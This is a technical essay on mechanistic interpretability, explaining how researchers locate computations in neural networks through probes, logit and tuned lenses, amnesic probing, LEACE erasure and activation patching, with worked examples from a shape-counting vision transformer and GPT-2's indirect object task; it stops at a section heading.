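# Locating the Computations Behind a Task in Neural Networks, and Testing Whether the Results Generalise

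## What it means to locate a computation in a neural network

Localisation is the attempt to find which parts of a trained neural network carry out a given task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Counting is a simple example of such a task. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count black shapes on an empty background. Each image contains one to ten shapes, each either a small square or a rectangle three squares long. The network outputs "2" for an image with one square and one rectangle, and "1" if the rectangle is removed. By the end of training, it was right on every image, including those held back for testing.

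So something in the network counts the shapes, or does something that gives the same answers on these images. It can't just measure the black area, because three black cells may be three squares or one rectangle. Otherwise, we can't tell from perfect accuracy which method the network uses. It might mark each shape once and add up the marks, or it might start from the black area and correct for the rectangles. Whichever method it uses, the computation could happen in one part of the network or be spread across it.

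### How the network gets from an image to a number

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into a grid of square patches and treated each patch as a token. Huang and Chang's network uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture 224 pixels on a side would become a sequence of 49 tokens. They drew every shape to fill whole patches, so the rectangle covers exactly three tokens and erasing it blanks only those three.

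A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. From then on each token has its own running vector, the residual stream. It passes through 12 layers, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

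where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (The formula omits some steps that rescale the vectors.)

The attention term moves information between tokens. Each layer here has 12 attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens in the sequence, takes a weighted mix of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to that token's stream. The other term comes from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which applies the same nonlinear function to each token separately. In counting, the MLP blocks may do arithmetic, but two shapes on different patches can jointly affect a number only if some attention head brings information about them together.

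A vision transformer of this kind has one extra token, the CLS token (for "class"), which corresponds to no part of the image. A final linear layer takes only that token's last vector as input and produces ten scores, called logits, one for each count from 1 to 10. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities, and the count with the highest probability is the network's answer. A language model such as GPT-2 has no CLS token, so it computes its prediction from the last token of the text and produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary.

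Because every layer only adds, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added. Localisation in transformers looks feasible in large part because one can examine what a single term in this sum contributed. But the terms are not independent. Each block takes the output of earlier blocks as input, so a component may matter mostly through its effect on later ones.

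### From a task to a measurement

To run experiments on a task such as counting, researchers have to represent it with a set of inputs whose correct answers they know and a number they compute from the output. Huang and Chang generated 100 images for each count from 1 to 10. To study the effect of one shape, they paired a clean image of two shapes with a corrupted copy that lacks one of them. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1". This difference changes gradually, so it can show effects too weak to change the model's answer.

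Altering a language model's internals and measuring the result became common between 2020 and 2022. Before that, most work on what large networks encode was correlational, according to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method for separating the routes by which a cause reaches its effect. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" reversed the preference. They then kept "nurse" in the text, set a single neuron or attention head to the value it takes for "man", and measured how far the preference moved. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls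 facts. They added noise to the words "Space Needle" in a prompt about its location, so that the model lost the answer "Seattle", and then restored one internal vector at a time to its clean value. Apart from those at the last token of the prompt, the vectors that did most to restore the answer were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked beyond single components and identified a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that together perform a task.

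Wang and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A sentence introduces two people and then names one of them again as the giver of something: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and used only single-token names so that the right and wrong answers would each be one token. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because success is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with earlier circuit work.

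How well GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, performs the task depends on the measure. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that it favoured the right name over the other 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but its average probability for the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts may differ, but some of the gap between 79.7% and 99.3% probably comes from the measure, since it is easier for a name to outrank one rival than the whole vocabulary. A component can also look important by one measure and unimportant by another. For example, a component that raises both names' logits equally does not change the logit difference.

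### Present, used, and to what end

The claim that layer 7 of the counting network "does the counting" could rest on different findings. A researcher may be able to recover the number of shapes from the layer's activations (the vectors of numbers that the network computes there), which shows that the information is present. Altering those activations may change the answer, which shows that the model uses the information. Or the layer may perform a particular operation on the information, such as adding up marks that earlier layers left. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these findings and gives examples from neuroscience of what goes wrong when people confuse them.

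Presence is the weakest of these. In one sense the count is already present in the pixels, since a good enough program could extract it. Finding that information is present is informative only if the extraction method is simple, so researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations.

Showing that a network uses a component does not show which operation the component performs. One component might mark where the shapes are, another might merge the rectangle's three patches into a single object, and others might add or carry the final total to the CLS token. Damaging any of them would change the answer. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the suspected operation beforehand and work out what else should follow from it. If a component holds the final total, swapping in its activation from a three-shape image should push the answer towards 3 wherever the shapes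 are. The same swap should not have this effect if the component only marks whether one patch is full.

A further complication is that the effect of disabling a component reflects both the component and the rest of the system's response to losing it. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, while permanent lesions to the same region cause deficits that fade. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where certain heads copy the right name to the output only after an experimenter has disabled the heads that normally do it.

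### Pearl's ladder, applied to counting

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be stated in causal terms. It sorts these claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Under its rule, evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

Association covers whatever one can learn by watching the network run. If a linear classifier recovers the count from layer 7 on new images, this shows that the count is linearly decodable from layer 7 on images of this kind, but not that layer 7 computes the count, because later layers may not use what the classifier found. The classifier may not even have found the count. More shapes usually mean more black patches, so it could do fairly well using only information about the total black area.

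On the second rung, the researcher sets an activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. A common method is activation patching, which copies the activation from a run on another input. If copying one token's layer-7 activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run turns "1" into "2", then changing that activation changes the answer under the conditions tested. Probing alone could not have shown this. The experiment does not show that this activation is the only counting mechanism, because other activations may have the same effect and the network may be able to reach "2" without this one. It also does not show that the result holds for circles or for photographs of apples. Joshi and colleagues treat that as a separate matter, transportability, which needs its own assumptions and tests.

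A counterfactual is a claim about one particular run, for example that a network that output "2" for an image would have output "1" if a certain activation had been different. Pearl's method for evaluating such a claim has three steps: infer the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, change the variable, and compute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held its activation for "The Colosseum is in". The answer would support a claim about that single run, but not the general claim that layer 5 encodes location or a prediction about other sentences. In their view, patching supplies only the middle step of Pearl's method, so most counterfactual claims in the field rest on second-rung evidence.

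This may be too strict. Vig and colleagues had pointed out that the usual obstacle to counterfactual knowledge doesn't apply to networks. A doctor cannot give the same patient drug A and drug B and compare the outcomes, but anyone can run the same sentence through a network twice, with and without a change. If the weights are fixed and nothing in the run is random, there are no hidden factors to infer, so rerunning the Eiffel Tower sentence with the other activation seems to give the counterfactual answer directly.

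That reply works for claims about the activation itself but is much less convincing for claims about the count. An activation copied from another image may also carry information about positions, sizes and anything else that differs between the two images, so we can't assume that the swap changes only the number of shapes. A counterfactual about the count must specify which aspect of the activation represents the count, and patching does not identify that aspect. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

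Presence therefore belongs on the first rung and use on the second. The operation is harder to place, because Joshi and colleagues put verbs such as "computes" and "performs" on the third rung, while the experiments that Hu and colleagues recommend for identifying an operation are mostly interventions, which belong on the second. A series of well-chosen interventions can rule out rival accounts without proving that the remaining account is the only possible one.

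In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models rate 186 claims from 50 papers, and about half (53.5%) used language from a higher rung than the method supported. Typically, the papers described patching results with "encodes" or "the circuit". If one treats such phrases as convention, the share falls to 47%. These figures are rough, because seven of the models agreed only moderately about which rung a claim's wording belonged to, and they don't measure whether the findings are correct.

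### The unit is part of the claim

A localisation claim names a kind of part, and that choice can determine the result before the experiment starts. Copying the residual stream of every token, at any one layer, from the two-shape run into the one-shape run always changes the output to "2", because the later layers compute only from those streams, so the result can't show where the computation happens. Copying a smaller unit, such as one token's stream, one attention head or one neuron (a single number in an activation), may not change the output to "2", so a change is some evidence that the unit matters.

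Small units, such as single neurons, are not always the best choice. Mueller and colleagues note that single neurons are easy to search one at a time, but that *n* neurons form $2^n$ possible groups. A meaningful quantity also may not correspond to any single neuron. Barez and colleagues describe how individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which has led researchers to look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Finding directions usually requires an extra model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The unit then depends partly on how that model was trained, and Joshi and colleagues stress that many different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well.

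Even the term "neuron" can refer to different parts of an MLP block. The block expands its input (from 768 numbers to 3,072 in a vision transformer of the size Huang and Chang used), applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and then compresses the result. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features treated the compressed output as the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the expanded representation instead and found far smaller circuits. These were as small and as faithful (as close to the full model's behaviour) as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons' poor reputation as units of analysis seems to come partly from where people measured them.

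The reported size of the IOI circuit depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, which is 18% of the 144 in GPT-2 small. Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, the same circuit is 1.1% of the total, because each head in it matters only at particular positions. They also left the MLP blocks running. Disabling any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these blocks together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore one answer to which *heads* matter while the MLP blocks work normally. Later researchers have sometimes treated the list as more definitive. For example, *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls these heads "ground truth" and scores a new search method by how well it recovers them.

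A list of heads also omits the connections between them. Wang and colleagues proposed that some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name. This account requires each group to feed the next, so they also tested connections by changing only what one head passes to another without going through other heads. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that a 2020 definition of a circuit used features as the units, that later work used heads and MLP blocks, and that researchers still disagree about what counts as a component.

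Hu and colleagues conclude that the choice of unit should be treated as a hypothesis that can be tested at neighbouring levels. If one neuron appears to track the count, for example, researchers can test whether the count can still be decoded from the other neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, the population still carries information about a task after researchers exclude the neurons that individually respond to it. The choice of unit also determines what counts as a replication. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features that span much the same subspaces, so a researcher who compares features would report a failure to replicate, while one who compares subspaces would report a success.

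## How to find out what activations contain

The standard tool for finding out whether activations contain a piece of information is the linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Huang and Chang's network has worked out the number of shapes by layer 7. She picks a layer and a token position, say the CLS token after layer 7, and runs the network on all 1,000 images. For each image she saves a vector of 768 numbers and the true count. She sets some images aside and uses the rest to fit a function that Barez and colleagues write as

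$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the saved vector. Fitting changes only $W$ and $b$, and the network itself stays as it was. If the probe treats the counts as ten separate classes, $g$ turns its scores into probabilities, and the researcher reports accuracy on the images she set aside. If the probe treats the count as a quantity, $g$ does nothing, and she reports

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

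which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average count.

The held-out images matter because the probe has so many weights. A regression on 768 numbers can usually fit 700 training images exactly, even if their counts are shuffled. Researchers therefore also penalise large weights, and they should choose the strength of the penalty using images that don't count towards the final score.

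Most studies repeat the procedure at every layer and plot the scores. The meaning of a rise depends on which tokens the probe is applied to. The CLS vector is the same for every image before the first layer, so a rise at the CLS token shows that information has arrived there. If the probe is applied to all the tokens at once, a rise means that the count has become easier for a linear function to extract, since each layer computes only from the one before and so cannot add information about the image. The peak does not show where the network computes the count in either case. A layer may only have moved or rearranged the count, and the residual stream carries a finished result through later layers until something overwrites it.

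### Ruling out other reasons for a good score

In the shape images, if each shape is equally likely to be a square or a rectangle, the black area alone predicts the count with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. A score of 0.85 from a probe on layer 7 therefore wouldn't be evidence that the network does more than pass the area along. Fitting the same regression to the raw pixels would reveal this problem, because a linear function of the pixels can add up black area but can't detect which black patches belong together.

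Researchers also fit the probe to an untrained copy of the network, because raw pixels are not a sufficient baseline. Even a transformer with random weights mixes its patches in nonlinear ways, and a probe may find something useful in the mixture. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports this comparison for ELMo, an older language model, using probes that label each word's part of speech. A linear probe labelled 96.6% of words correctly at ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version with untrained context-mixing layers, so training those layers seems to have added almost nothing to the probe's accuracy.

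Their control task suggests otherwise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "love", for example, would have the same label in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

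| Activations | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |

The probe apparently relies more on word identity in the untrained version than in the trained one. The same results are a reason for caution when comparing accuracy across layers, since layer 1 may have the higher accuracy only because words are easier to recognise there.

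Images have no vocabulary, so a control for counting has to target whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a useful example. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control. For counting, one could shuffle the counts among images with the same black area. A probe that detects only area would score equally well before and after the shuffle.

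*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the best probe for a control task simply memorises each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a random-label task, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had shown the opposite. Selectivity assumes that activations contain no information about the random labels, but they do contain the word's identity, which determines its label. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and I would treat a low value only as a reason for suspicion.

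Random splits also have a weakness, because the held-out inputs may closely resemble the training inputs. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether a linear method could recover what a concept belongs to, such as Japan for Tokyo. For places, they fitted the method on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. Across four models and several subject areas, accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.84, and it fell below 0.02 when they shuffled the correct answers among concepts at the same level. In the shapes example, one could hold out every image of six squares and one rectangle. The training images would then include some with seven shapes and some with nine black patches, but none with both.

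### How powerful the probe should be

A probe can be too weak to find what a layer represents, or powerful enough to compute the answer itself. Suppose a layer encodes the count along a single direction, with 1 at one end and 10 at the other. A linear probe can recover the count but can't separate odd counts from even ones, because no single threshold along that direction divides them. A small MLP probe could learn to separate them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer represents oddness when the probe computed it from the count.

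In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the extra power helped little. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech, only 0.1 points more than the linear probe, but it also reached 92.8% on the random labels. Reducing it to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the MLP probe scored 92.3% and the simpler probe 89.0%. But the MLP probe scored even higher on the control, so the gain is hard to interpret.

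*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message includes a description of the probe, so a more complicated probe scores better only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than it lengthens the description. The score therefore measures how hard the count is to extract, not just whether a probe can extract it.

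### Decoding with the model's own parts

A language model already has a component that turns activations into words, namely the final linear map from the residual stream to the logits. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that map $W_U$ to an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The logit lens needs no training or labels. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 12-layer model that has seen the sequence A B C A B, where the lens might show C entering the top 20 candidates for the next token at layer 6 and ranking first by the last layer. The same method would work on the counting network if we applied the network's final layer to the CLS vector after layer 7.

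The trouble is that earlier layers need not store information in the format that the final map expects. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U (A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the resulting probabilities close to the model's own final output, whether or not that output is right, so this too needs no labels. But training on this target makes the tuned lens a probe for the final answer, with a probe's weaknesses. In the counting network, it could learn to guess "7" at layer 3 from the black area, long before the network has counted the shapes. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. They also describe a 2026 alternative, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned correction with the average effect of small changes at layer $\ell$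 on the final residual stream. It aims to show what an activation makes the model likely to say, including later in the text, but it is noisy in early layers.

All these lenses express an activation as scores for single tokens. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a more flexible method that moves the activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue. The new prompt might show a few words, each repeated after an arrow (cat → cat, 135 → 135, hello → hello), and end with a question mark. The researcher runs the model on this prompt, replacing the activation at the question mark with the one under study, and reads the continuation. If the activation came from the end of a list of seven fruits and the model continues with "seven", the activation supplied the number, or information the model used to produce it. The researcher can choose any prompt, position and layer. Inserting the activation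 at the last layer, where only the output map remains, gives the logit lens.

Patchscopes is an intervention, since it overwrites an activation and measures the effect on the output, but it measures that effect on a new prompt. The result shows that the model can turn this activation into "seven" when given a suitable prompt, but not whether it did anything similar while reading the list. The layers after the insertion point also act as a very powerful probe. If the activation contains the individual fruits but not their number, those layers may count them. Barez and colleagues report a similar problem with models that researchers have trained to describe activations in words. These models often seem to reconstruct the original input and answer from that.

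Failure is also hard to interpret, because the new prompt may put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may then garble information that it normally handles well. A sensible check is to insert activations from unrelated texts and see how often the model still outputs "seven".

### Removing what the probe found

None of these decoders shows that the model uses the information they find. Hu and colleagues note that in human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses information by deleting it and checking what the model can no longer do.

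They fit a linear probe and then remove the part of each activation that the probe relies on. For a probe with one direction $w$, this is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

One round of removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the same information along another direction. Researchers therefore repeat the removal until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations.

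Elazar and colleagues applied it to the last layer of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In the results below, the word was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it. Before any removal, BERT did this about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Commonest label (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
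|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

In the best-known result from Elazar and colleagues' study, a probe could find where phrases start and end quite well, yet deleting this information from the last layer did not harm word prediction. Only the output step follows that layer, so the test doesn't show whether earlier layers use the information. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, word prediction got somewhat worse.

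The evidence in the top row is weak for the opposite reason. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the activation, and the random control did nearly as much damage. When BERT was given the correct labels back and its output step was retrained, accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

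Their layer-by-layer results are a good argument against using probe accuracy to judge how much a model relies on information at a given layer. Probes could recover coarse part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11. If removing the information did no damage, that would still prove little, because the model may have a second copy or rebuild it. After removal at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered coarse part of speech with a loss of only 6 to 13 points.

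### Removing it cleanly

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With INLP, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the targeted ones for grammatical relations and fine part of speech, so the experiment could no longer show that BERT used either. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label, pointing from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. Removing grammatical relations this way took out 41 directions instead of 779 and lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing random directions barely changed it. BERT therefore seems to use the information, but most of the original drop in accuracy came from damage to other information.

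Mean projection works for a reason that *LEACE* (2023) makes exact. If every label has the same average activation, no linear probe trained with a standard (convex) loss can beat a constant guess, and the converse holds as well. The proof of the first half is short. A linear probe's average output for a label is its output on that label's average activation, and with a convex loss, spread around that average can only make the expected loss worse. If all the averages coincide, the probe has nothing left to gain. The paper then derives the smallest edit that makes them coincide:

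$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that covary with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech this removes 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360. For ten counts it would remove at most nine.

The guarantee still allows some linear information to remain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can rank two groups differently even when their averages are equal. Suppose the score is always 0 for one group, while for the other it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both average 0, yet a cut-off at 0.5 sorts 95% of cases correctly if the groups are equally large. Nonlinear information can also survive, and a transformer's later layers can convert it back into linear form because they are nonlinear. *LEACE* partly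 addresses this by erasing at every layer in turn, so that each erasure removes what the previous layer rebuilt in linear form. Doing this for parts of speech raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B, a language model, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, which would have made parts of speech look far more important than they are.

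A deeper problem with deletion may be that it produces activations that no input could produce. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared deleting a property with switching it to another value. They edited whether BERT's activations marked a sentence's subject as singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to check how fully the edit worked and how much it disturbed the number of another noun. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, INLP, which deletes the property, scored 0.46 in the last layer, while a method that uses the same classifiers to switch singular to plural scored 0.83. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion scored lower because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so an activation without one matches no possible sentence. The probes used for checking were not trained on such activations either, which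 may exaggerate the gap. The same problem applies to counting, because every image has some number of shapes, so the count can be changed from three to seven but not removed.

Editing an activation to switch a value can also fail even when the value can be decoded. Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activation for Paris, added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now preferred Germany. On Llama 3.1 8B, these edits worked on average 56% of the time across subject areas, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. On Qwen3 14B, their method decoded the categories of animals and other organisms with 80% accuracy, but edits to those categories changed the answer only 12% of the time.

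## How to find out which activations the model uses

Activation patching copies a whole activation from a run on another input, so the researcher only has to know that the two inputs differ in the count. Edits that delete or switch a property also require her to know how the network represents that property.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs. For the earlier pair of images, one with two shapes and a copy with one of them erased, the runs are:

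1. Clean run: run the network on the clean image and save the activations under study.
2. Corrupted run: run it on the corrupted image and record the output.
3. Patched run: run it on the corrupted image again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value and let the later layers compute from that.

The researcher then measures how far the patch moved the output back towards the clean one. With the logit difference LD between "2" and "1", the usual score is

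$$\text{effect restored} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run, the patch restores (1.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.6 of the effect. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Scores can fall outside this range. A component that works against the right answer gets a negative score. Barez and colleagues warn that scores become very large when the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to 0.

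Searching the counting network's attention heads would mean repeating the patched run 144 times, once per head, and averaging each head's score over many pairs of images. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because if three heads pass the same information along a chain, patching any one of them may restore most of the effect.

### Choosing the pair of inputs

Patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence shows which ones keep track of the language and may not reveal anything about how the model recalls the fact. Components that behave the same way on both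 inputs don't show up, even if the task requires them. If the inputs differ in more than one way, as when erasing a square changes both the count and the black area, the results don't show which difference a component handles.

Zhang and Nanda first corrupted the second "John" in IOI sentences such as the one about Mary and John, for example by changing it to "Mary", which reverses the right answer. Patching single heads missed most of the three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow differences between inputs to explore what each component tracks, and broad ones to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

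### Which run to patch

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose components A and B are active on the clean input and inactive on the corrupted one, and a later component C produces the answer.

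| When C produces the answer | Copying clean A into the corrupted run | Copying corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Only if A and B are both active | No effect, because B is still inactive | Breaks the answer |
| If either A or B is active | Restores the answer | No effect, because B is still active |

A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss A entirely.

An activation that is "sufficient" to restore an output can still depend on earlier components. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean value into a run on random words restores "Prize", even though the neuron normally depends on the head, because the head already contributed to that value in the clean run.

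### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation removes a component's contribution, so it needs no second input. The simplest version replaces the activation with zeros. But zero has no special meaning in the network, and an activation may have a large constant part that later layers depend on. Mean ablation keeps that part by using the activation's average over many inputs. In a counting task, however, later layers might process an average over images with one to ten shapes as if it came from an image with five or six. Ablating the component could then do little harm on a five-shape image and a lot on a ten-shape one. Resampling uses the activation from another real input, as patching from a corrupted run does.

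Ablation also affects everything the activation contributes. If ablating a head makes the network miscount, the head may have carried the count or something the network needs for any image. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer patching in most situations.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used both methods on a task related to counting. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads, prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C. The prompts asked for one of two words, such as "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference between the words. The researchers looked for small sets of heads that explain this shift.

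They gave each set of heads two scores, for which 1 is the best possible value. The removal score measures how much of the shift disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero. The recovery score measures how closely the shift reappears when those outputs are replaced by their averages from prompts with the other count. When all the Bs came first, a single head scored 0.91 on removal and 0.97 on recovery. When all the Cs came first, even 12 heads scored only 0.66 and 0.76. Random heads from the same layers removed almost none of the shift in either case (0.02 and 0.04).

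The removal and recovery scores are better evidence together than separately. A high removal score could mean that the ablation damaged the model generally, and a high recovery score could come from heads that can influence the output but that the model doesn't need. Even together, the scores don't isolate the effect of the count, because changing the number of Bs also changes the symbols' positions, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

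### How to measure the effect

The logit difference suits patching because it is roughly the sum of each component's direct contribution. Probability is not additive in this way, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Measuring a patch's effect by the change in probability can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching would detect two heads in GPT-2 small that are known to do this in the IOI task. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In the corrupted run, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and detection required a drop of about 0.027. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, so that head went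 undetected, but it was detected when they measured the logit difference instead.

The logit difference can also make damage to the network look like a partial repair. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, and a patch that merely damages the network can shrink this gap. In the worked example, a patch that made the logits for "1" and "2" equal would bring the logit difference from −2.0 to 0 and score 0.4. Checking the two logits separately helps, because a real repair should raise the logit for "2".

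The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full output distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

This measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In the counting network, it would detect a patch that makes the answer "7", which might not change the logit difference between "2" and "1". But it also picks up changes unrelated to the task, especially in a language model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Accuracy is the least useful measure for exploring, because it changes only when the top answer does. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since each takes little extra computation once the run is done, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

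### Patching a single connection

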